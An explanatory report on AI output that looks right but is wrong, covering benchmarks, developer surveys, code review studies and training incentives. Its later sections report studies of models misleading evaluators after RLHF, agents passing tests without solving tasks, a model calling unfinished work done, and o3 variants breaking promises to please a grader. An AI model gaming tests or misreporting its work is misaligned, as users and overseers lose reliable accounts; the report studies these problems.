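# Plausible-looking AI errors in code, law, medicine and research

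## What a plausible-looking error is

A plausible-looking error is a fault in AI output that a competent reader would not notice without a separate check. Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, produce text, including computer code, by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use them to write software, research points of law, write up medical consultations and draft scientific papers. The results are nearly always grammatical and well organised, but some are wrong.

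Code from a model often has sensible names, helpful comments and a clean layout, but does something slightly different from what the programmer wanted. In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that a function the model has made up causes an error message as soon as anyone runs the program. "With code you get a powerful form of fact checking for free," he wrote, whereas a reader of ordinary prose needs a critical eye and practice in checking facts. He was worried about code that runs without an error message but does the wrong thing, because programmers may not test code that looks good.

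If Willison is right, law, medicine and research should be worse off than software, because work such as a legal brief can't be tested by running it. But they may not be, because they have their own checks. Opposing lawyers look up each other's citations, journals send papers to reviewers, and the doctor who signs a clinical note was usually in the room. It is an open question whether these fields also get AI output that looks right but is wrong, as software does, and whether their checks catch it.

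### Existence errors, support errors and omissions

A model's false statements are usually called hallucinations, meaning statements that neither the model's sources nor the facts support, but people use the word loosely. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of AI tools for legal research, noted that one executive at the legal publisher Thomson Reuters seemed to mean only invented cases and statutes, while another meant any answer that sounds plausible and is completely false. Its rival LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents. The paper points out that a tool could meet that standard by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against school segregation. This report therefore needs more precise terms.

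An existence error is a reference to a case, paper, quotation or software function that does not exist. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking scientific references, describes the research version as a citation that looks plausible in form and content but matches no valid scholarly record. It checks each reference's title, authors, web address or identifier, venue and year against authoritative sources. Some cases are unclear, such as a reference with a real title and the wrong authors. *CiteAudit* disregards minor formatting slips and incomplete entries, but someone still has to decide how garbled a reference to a real paper must be before it counts as nonexistent.

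A support error is a reference to a real source that does not say what the text claims it says. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, research and code, gives an example from a model's output. The model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and it cited the SimpleQA paper. That paper exists and the citation details are correct, but SimpleQA requires questions whose answers do not change over time. In code, the nearest equivalent is a call to a real function that does not do what the program relies on it to do.

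A citation can be wrong even when the statement it accompanies is true. Magesh and colleagues imagine an answer that correctly says the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. They call such an answer "misgrounded" and count it as a hallucination, since a lawyer who relied on the citation would have no authority for the point.

An omission is something that should be in the text but is missing, so what counts as one depends on what the text is expected to contain. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had doctors mark a sentence of a consultation as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, which examined instructions for patients leaving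 hospital, counted missing information only if it was necessary for safe and effective care. A note with several omissions under the first definition could have none under the second.

All twelve examples in this table are fictitious.

| Field | Existence error (invented example) | Support error (invented example) | Omission (invented example) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A program loads a library called "quickledger", which nobody ever published. | A program treats the result of a real clock function as local time; the function returns Greenwich time. | A payment routine has no step for a card that the bank declines. |
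| Law | A brief cites *Harlow v. Penning Freight*, which no court ever decided. | A brief cites a real ruling on shop leases for a rule about home tenants. | A memo states the filing deadline and leaves out the exception for minors, though the client is 16. |
| Medicine | An answer cites a national guideline on migraine that no health body ever issued. | An answer cites a real trial for a drug's safety in children; the trial enrolled only adults. | A note records chest pain and leaves out that it spread to the left arm. |
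| Research | A review cites a paper on soil fungi by two real ecologists who never wrote it. | A review cites a real survey for the cause of burnout; the survey measured only how common burnout is. | A summary reports a trial's main result and leaves out that a third of the patients dropped out. |

Some hallucinations don't include a reference that a reader could look up. For example, a clinical note may record an examination that never took place. For these errors, we use the general term "hallucination."

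Developers' main remedy for invented references is retrieval, in which software searches a collection for documents that seem relevant and gives their text to the model along with the user's question. The model then answers from that text. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam. But the search can still return the wrong documents, and the model can misread the right ones.

Fan and colleagues found that web search reduced bad references proportionally more than it reduced claims their sources didn't support. They gave deliberately hard research questions to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, and required it to cite its sources. With web search, the share of claims that failed a check for a real and correct reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share that the cited source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode on, failed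 references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Newer models have since overtaken both, and ordinary questions are easier than these. Still, in this test, a user who checked only that each source existed would have accepted most of the faulty claims.

### Why fluent writing hides careless work

Readers have never checked everything. They look for signs of carelessness, such as clumsy sentences or a disjointed argument, and read more carefully when they find them. These signs were useful because good prose used to take education and time, so a writer who produced it had probably taken care over the content too. A model can now produce good prose with almost no effort from the writer. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) observes that a scientific manuscript can now have clean figures, properly formatted references and confident writing even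 when the study was hasty and the results are thin.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found traces of this in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. They scored the complexity of each paper's writing, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of AI assistance, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The researchers inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, and they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A weak paper also doesn't necessarily contain errors. But an editor who took sophisticated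 prose as a sign of quality would have been misled by the AI-assisted papers.

The job market offers a parallel. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the website Freelancer.com before and after the site gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer called back fell by 52%. Employers turned instead to work histories, which are harder to improve with a writing tool.

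Experiments on readers also support this. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate, from a model's explanations, how likely its answers were to be correct. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Most participants knew little about the subjects, and the models were much weaker than today's, so the size of the effect may be different for a specialist reading a current model's output. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low, participants got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

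In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), readers rated fluent falsehoods about as highly as true text (6.28 against 5.78 on average). Chance could explain the gap, but that doesn't prove there is no real difference. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues watched people assess chatbot answers over three rounds of increasingly dense tasks. As the tasks got denser, the assessors relied more on how an answer looked and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The study is largely interpretive and doesn't measure how often this happened, but the assessors were there specifically to evaluate the answers, unlike most users.

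### Error rate, miss rate and the cost of checking

An error rate is the share of units that contain an error, and the unit may be a sentence, a claim, an answer or a whole document. Fan and colleagues report hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search of 33.0% in law, 29.6% in research, 29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in coding. The first three figures are shares of individual claims, but the coding figure is a share of whole answers, so the similar rates don't mean the problem is the same size in every field. One invented function makes a whole coding answer count as faulty, while one false claim in a legal answer doesn't stop its other claims from counting as correct. The benchmark's overall average combines all four figures.

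A rate per sentence therefore can't be compared directly with a rate per document. A document has many sentences, and a single bad one is enough to count the whole document as wrong, so the same text will usually have a much higher error rate per document. How much higher depends on the length of the documents and on whether the errors cluster in a few of them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lower figure matches the rate per sentence in the clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined. Some of that range may reflect differences in model quality, but nobody can tell how much before sorting out the units and definitions.

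The miss rate is the share of errors that a given check fails to catch. A compiler, a colleague and a hurried reader each have their own miss rate for each kind of error. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, measured it for 800 online workers. Each worker read one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had planted errors in most of the explanations. Readers missed about 31% of the contradictions, 34% of the invented details and 61% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the explanations that had none, so some of the detections were probably luck. A confident tone cut the odds of detection by roughly two fifths compared with a neutral one.

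Moral judgement is an odd place to test this, since there is no case report or patient record to check, and the percentages should not be applied to lawyers or doctors. The low score for omissions is easier to generalise, because nothing in the text shows readers that a sentence is missing, whereas they can at least doubt a false one.

Competent people can also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against better evidence or one's own judgement. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides its effects into errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A gap in a text may well cause an error of omission, but the two are distinct. Knowing about AI may not be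 enough protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy still followed a model's erroneous advice. The review treats the wider evidence of harm from such reliance as limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

Verification cost is the time, skill and money needed to find out whether an output is right. It varies greatly with the kind of error. Looking up whether a case or a paper exists may take a minute. To find a support error in a legal answer, as Magesh and colleagues describe it, the user has to open the cited source, read and understand it, judge its authority and compare it with the claim. They think this makes such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. When Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates check about 120 claims from ten answers to research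 questions, the work took around ten hours, because the students had to understand the papers first. Even then, the two disagreed on 7.5% of their judgements about whether a source supported a claim. Omissions can take even more work to find, since a checker has to go back through the whole consultation, contract or literature to learn what the text left out.

### Frequency is not harm

How often errors occur, how often readers miss them and how much damage they do are separate matters, and a study that measures one may reveal little about the others. In the 450 clinical notes that Asgari and colleagues examined, all from their own note-writing system, omissions were more common than hallucinations but less often serious. Doctors found hallucinations in 191 of the notes' 12,999 sentences. They also found that the notes omitted 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts,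 where omissions have to be counted because the missing sentences appear only there. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, and 44% of the hallucinations were major, against 16.7% of the omissions. Because omissions were so much more common, however, the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations.

An error that "could change" something also does not necessarily change it. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found both hallucinations and omissions in AI summaries of 100 emergency visits, but judged the average potential for harm from an individual error to be low. A low average can still include a rare error that could cause severe harm. Most studies do not analyse the risks to patients. In a review that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites, only one of 30 studies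 of AI medical summaries did.

A model's notes should be compared with notes written by people, not with perfect ones. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that notes written by people contain, on average, at least one error and four omissions each. Whether a model's errors leave patients worse off depends on how they compare with people's mistakes, and on whether the doctor who signs the note is as likely to spot them.

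## Software code, where the concern began

Programmers adopted AI tools early and in large numbers. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 49,000 developers and found that 84% used the tools or planned to. The most common problem, chosen by 66%, was "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite". Some 45% said that debugging AI-generated code (finding and fixing its faults) was more time-consuming. Only 4% reported no problems.

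These figures are shares of developers, not error rates for the code. A developer who met one almost-right answer all year counts the same towards the 66% as one who meets several a day. VentureBeat reported the 45% as developers who found that debugging took more time than expected, but the answer option didn't specify a comparison. Stack Overflow also recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list (Our World in Data, *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, 2026), so they are not a random sample of programmers.

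Stack Overflow has also published three different figures for how many developers trusted AI's accuracy in that survey. Its results page gives 33% (3.1% who trusted it highly and 29.6% who trusted it somewhat), against 46% who distrusted it. The company's analysis gave 29%, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), possibly by counting only the "somewhat" group. The next year's survey page gave 31%. The 33% is the safest to use because the results page shows how it breaks down. On that measure, trust had fallen by ten points in a year.

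Stack Overflow (2026) changed its survey's answer options, and 87% of respondents chose one that expressed some trust in AI. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier ones because most of the new options came with conditions. The largest group, 48%, trusted AI when they could easily verify the output. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

The software company Sonar asked more directly about code that looks right in an October 2025 survey of 1,149 people, mostly software engineers, who had used AI at work. In its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 61% agreed that AI "often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable", though most of them agreed only somewhat. Reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code for 38%, and less for 27%. Almost half (48%) completely agreed that they always check AI code before committing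 it (saving it to the project's history). Another 27% somewhat agreed, which leaves it unclear how often they check.

Sonar sells SonarQube, a tool for checking code, and its report ends with a chapter promoting the tool. The company benefits when people worry about AI code, and some of its headlines encourage that worry. Sonar announces that 96% of developers don't fully trust AI code to work correctly, but this figure includes everyone who didn't "completely agree" that they trusted it, even those who somewhat agreed.

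### Developers' impressions and the clock

People can also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers expected AI to save them time, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

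The trial measured time, not errors, so it can't show that almost-right code caused the delay. Its results are also now best treated as historical, because it tested tools from early 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor Pro with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 newcomers. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

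The researchers think these numbers probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI. The researchers believe AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year before, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much more.

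### What the automatic checks catch

Code usually goes through several checks before anyone relies on it. A small invented example shows how a fault can get past them. Suppose a hospital wants the median waiting time, which is the middle value in a list sorted from shortest to longest. A model writes this function in the programming language Python:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers."""
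    middle = len(values) // 2
    if len(values) % 2 == 1:
        return values[middle]
    return (values[middle - 1] + values[middle]) / 2
```

The programmer tests the function on two lists. For 1, 2, 3 it correctly returns 2, and for 10, 20, 30, 40 it correctly returns 25, the average of the two middle numbers. Then the hospital enters real waiting times of 5, 90 and 10 minutes, and the function returns 90 instead of the correct median, 10.

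The function picks the value in the middle of the list but never sorts the list. Both test lists happened to be in order already, as lists that people make up often are. Every line does something sensible, but the line `values = sorted(values)` is missing.

A compiler translates code into instructions a computer can run. It rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and in many languages it also rejects mismatched types, such as a date where the code needs a number. Python instead uses an interpreter, which finds many such mistakes only when it reaches the line that contains them. An invented function in a rarely used part of a Python program may therefore go unnoticed for months, which limits the free fact-checking that Willison described. The median function breaks no rules, so neither a compiler nor an interpreter would reject it.

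Static analysis means inspecting code without running it. Tools such as SonarQube search for known signs of trouble, for example a result that the program calculates but never uses, or text from a web form that goes straight into a database command. They can examine every line, including lines that no test reaches. A thorough tool might warn that the median function crashes on an empty list. It would probably not flag the missing sort, because taking the middle item of an unsorted list is valid code and sometimes what the programmer wants. Only the function's name and description show that it is wrong here.

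Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. They can catch code that runs without errors but does the wrong thing, though only for inputs that somebody thought to try. A third test, on the list 3, 1, 2, would have exposed the fault, since the function returns 1 and the median is 2. Programmers can also generate thousands of random lists and compare the answers with those of a trusted median function, but most new code has no trusted version to compare against.

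Models now write many of the tests as well. In Sonar's survey, 75% of respondents said their team or company used AI to generate tests. When one model writes both a function and its tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding, so the tests pass even though the function is wrong. An agent, a model that carries out a multi-step task on its own, can also tailor its code to pass the tests without solving the intended problem.

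### What reviewers reject after the tests pass

In many projects, another programmer reads each change before it is added. METR (2026) studied how often such reviewers would reject AI code that had passed automated tests. The code was written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model receives a description of a problem and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix it, which an automated grader then tests.

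METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the benchmark's problems. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch.

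The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection didn't necessarily mean the code was bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each acceptance rate by 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, for instance, its adjusted score was 50%. Even after adjustment, they would have turned down roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automated grader did.

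Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, even though, like the median function, they had passed every test. But maintainers also rejected patches for poor code quality, such as wordy code or a style that didn't follow the project's standards, so "half" overstates how often the code did the wrong thing. The problems also varied by model. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 had fewer patches that failed the tests and more whose only problem was quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved on quality.

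Strict maintainers don't seem to explain the whole gap. METR got very similar results when it counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. OpenAI has warned that tests from open-source projects can also be too strict, because programmers wrote them to confirm one particular fix, and a good patch that works differently may fail. If this happened often, the models' scores would be too low. But when METR had maintainers look at 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, it found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

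Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments from a reviewer and tries again. This made the conditions harder than ordinary work, but METR also made them easier by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems and doesn't claim to have found a lasting limit on what models can do.

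The study doesn't give a miss rate for human review because nobody knows how many faults remained in the patches maintainers accepted. To catch the error in the median function, a reviewer has to notice that a line is missing. They probably will if they stop to think about what a median is, but may not if they have thirty more changes to read that afternoon.

AI seems to be adding to reviewers' work, at least in companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million records of work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. This is better evidence of a bottleneck in checking than Sonar's survey, because it comes from records of what people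 did and from researchers who don't sell a remedy. It's unclear from the records whether the agents' code had more faults or reviewers checked it more carefully.

Awan (2026) found something different in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, which followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which is consistent with automation bias, but the same happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Awan therefore attributes the change to wider changes in how people develop software. Developers working with agents also tested their code slightly more carefully than before. The two studies disagree about whether reviews got slower or faster, perhaps because company teams and the projects in Awan's data work differently.

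### Faults that reach users

The last check after review is production, when people use the software for real. Users supply inputs that no programmer thought of, which can expose faults that every earlier check missed, though by then the damage may be done. Production is much better at exposing crashes than wrong answers. The median function stops with an error message if the hospital's list is empty, and someone investigates. But if the list is out of order, the function returns a waiting time of 90 minutes, and the error goes unnoticed unless a manager thinks that figure looks odd.

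Developers seem to be more cautious about using AI on live systems. When they develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know well and 61% use it to debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). AI-written code still gets into those systems. In Sonar's survey, 58% said their team or company used AI in work on business-critical software.

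### How much still applies in late 2026

Most of this evidence dates from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research and development are growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to finish it. In its original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks, and some abilities were still improving exponentially.

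The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. A current model would be unlikely to forget to sort a list, and maintainers would probably accept more of its patches. Weak evidence suggests that the maintainers' acceptance rate was rising about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR looked only at models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year and could easily have been zero.

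The new results are also strongest where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that in METR's latest tests, the models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement than on coding. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Everyday programming also calls for judgement, such as working out what a vague request means or which unusual inputs matter.

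Longer tasks also give reviewers more code to read. The human patches in METR's maintainer study changed about 17 lines on average, few enough for a careful reviewer to check each one. A task that would take a skilled person several days can produce far more code, and a reviewer who can't read it all has to rely on the tests.

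## Why models produce convincing errors

The same models write code and legal briefs, and developers train them in much the same way whatever the subject. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers score the model's answers and adjust it to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If either stage favours answers that merely look right, convincing errors should appear in law, medicine and research as well as in software.

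### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that both pretraining and post-training contribute to convincing errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts its explanation with pretraining. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday never appeared in the training documents, 365 dates look equally plausible and 364 of them are wrong. The paper estimates how often this happens using Alan Turing's idea that if many items in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least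 about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The paper also has a more general result. Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The paper proves that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two corrections

The first correction is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones, as a question about someone's birthday does. The second correction is small when the model's probabilities match the training text well, as pretraining aims to make them. A model that couldn't tell valid statements from errors at all would misclassify half of them, so nearly everything it wrote on that subject would be wrong. It could avoid errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would predict text very badly.

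A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), points out an oddity in the framework behind this work. The framework defines a "fact" as anything the training documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the training text contains no errors. Even so, the birthday argument fits facts that a model has to recall, such as the name of a case or a paper, better than it fits summaries of a document in the prompt, so it explains existence errors better than support errors. Kalai and colleagues mainly attribute mistakes about text in the prompt to models that are poorly suited to the task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that spells words out step by step got it right.

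Developers could use post-training to teach models to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right:

```
Guess:    0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points
Abstain:  0 points
```

When a test gives no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing improves a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. As an invented example, suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40. The second guesses and gets four of them right. It scores 64 against 60 and ranks higher, although it has given 36 wrong answers and the first model none. This scoring also favours confident detail, because a specific guess such as "September 30"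 might earn the point, while "sometime in autumn" won't.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in the paper give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gives only partial credit. The ten include exams in science and general knowledge, and SWE-bench, the coding benchmark used in METR's study of maintainers. A model that reports it couldn't fix a problem on SWE-bench gets zero, the same as one that submits a bad patch. The incentive to guess is therefore the same for code as for text.

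The paper doesn't measure how many of a model's errors come from this incentive, and developers also use private evaluations that may score doubt differently. The paper's only comparison of a model before and after post-training uses GPT-4, now a very old model. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after post-training.

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks are scored. They would instruct the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 30% chance of being right would then be worth 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so abstaining would be better. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being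 right is higher than *t*.

### Training on people's approval

Many answers can't be scored against an answer key, so developers also use people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook certain mistakes, the ratings don't penalise those mistakes, and training may even make them more common.

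Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on reading and programming. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve puzzles. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct judgements and didn't tell evaluators whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

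The table shows how often the evaluators failed to spot wrong answers. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Miss rate before | Miss rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted judgements of people who evaluated similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of users on a website that compares chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
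| Programming | Passing two very simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models' accuracy barely improved, but evaluators approved of their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the programs written after training, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests, but the answers had become harder to judge. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions, such as a set of economic statistics, were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that still passed the evaluators' tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests.

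In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy rose, and the remaining wrong answers fooled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the problem came from what was rewarded rather than from this kind of training in general.

This experiment tests more directly than any other described here whether one cause produces convincing errors in both code and text, but it has some weaknesses. The programming model was trained on two simple tests, not on human approval. Wen and colleagues chose them because students in a pilot study had checked programs with about 2.4 simple tests each. The evaluators also had only three minutes, too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), so they had to rely partly on the argument. The models were small even for 2024, and developers have changed their methods since, so the percentages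 are out of date. The mechanism could still operate wherever the people or programs that score a model's work miss some of its mistakes.

### Work that looks finished

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described something similar in newer models in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He calls it apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look well done at the expense of doing it well. In his experience, it is worst on large tasks and on tasks that a program can't easily check.

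He once had a model set up some computers with an existing script. The script printed errors, but the model reported only that the task was done. Another time, he asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of handling several jobs at once. It added new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without running the new code. In its report, it called this an "additive approach". When he asked directly whether it had made the conversion, it said that it hadn't. A second model acting as reviewer caught some of these problems, but the first model's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work was sound.

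Greenblatt blames poor scoring of hard-to-check work during training, which is close to what Wen and colleagues found on a small scale. But his evidence is mostly his own experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he gives no overall error rate. He often leaves models to work alone for long periods on very hard problems, which he says probably makes the behaviour more common and easier to notice. He can't always distinguish it from a lack of ability. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversold its work less.

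Nearly all his examples come from software and machine-learning research. He has the impression that models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check, but he suspects that this has a partly separate cause.

For tasks like his own, he gave about a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. He thought it very likely to persist where experts often disagree and checking an answer is not much easier than producing it. Much legal argument and some medical and scientific judgement fit that description. If he is right, the problem could fade from everyday code but remain in those fields.

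In August 2026, researchers compared 20 models to see whether those that cheat when working as agents also make things up in ordinary answers. To check for cheating, they asked each model to write a function that recognises prime numbers. One of the supplied tests wrongly required 7 to be classified as not prime, so a model could pass every test only by building in the wrong answer. To check for made-up answers, they asked each model how to convert a length of time with "durc", a software tool that doesn't exist.

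The two behaviours were correlated. Every model that often invented instructions for the fictional tool also cheated often on the prime-number task. But the correlation came mainly from models at the extremes and disappeared among those in the middle. A second measure of overconfidence, whether a model mentioned a failed test when describing its work, correlated more weakly with cheating, and that correlation could have been chance.

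Either a general tendency to bluff or differences between companies could explain the result. OpenAI's and Google's models tended to score high on both tests while an Anthropic model tended to score low, perhaps because Anthropic works harder on both problems. The question about "durc" extends the evidence from agents to a plain written answer, but it is still about software, and nobody has shown the same correlation for invented court cases or medical guidelines.

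### Habit or goal

Pursuing a high score might lead a model to produce work that only looks good. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this pursuit of high scores in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader, the program that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse.

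Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. With a version from late in training, the copy whose documents said the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's honesty therefore came to depend much more on what the documents said the grader rewards as training went on. Tests of coding style, such as which kind of loop to use, showed a similar trend on average.

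A model like this is dangerous when its grader makes mistakes, because it will aim for whatever the grader marks as correct. The experiment covered only coding and honesty tasks, and the public never used these versions of o3, so it doesn't show how often a released model writes a misleading legal or medical answer for this reason.

Critics of Greenblatt's account think the faults he describes are more like reflexes, habits that earned high scores in training and persist whether or not they achieve anything. A model can agree that the user hates a behaviour and then repeat it, which would be odd if it were seeking the user's approval. The critics accept that models can adapt to a grader but doubt that this explains the everyday faults. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since Greenblatt attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of habits and doesn't think the models are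 deliberately sabotaging his work.

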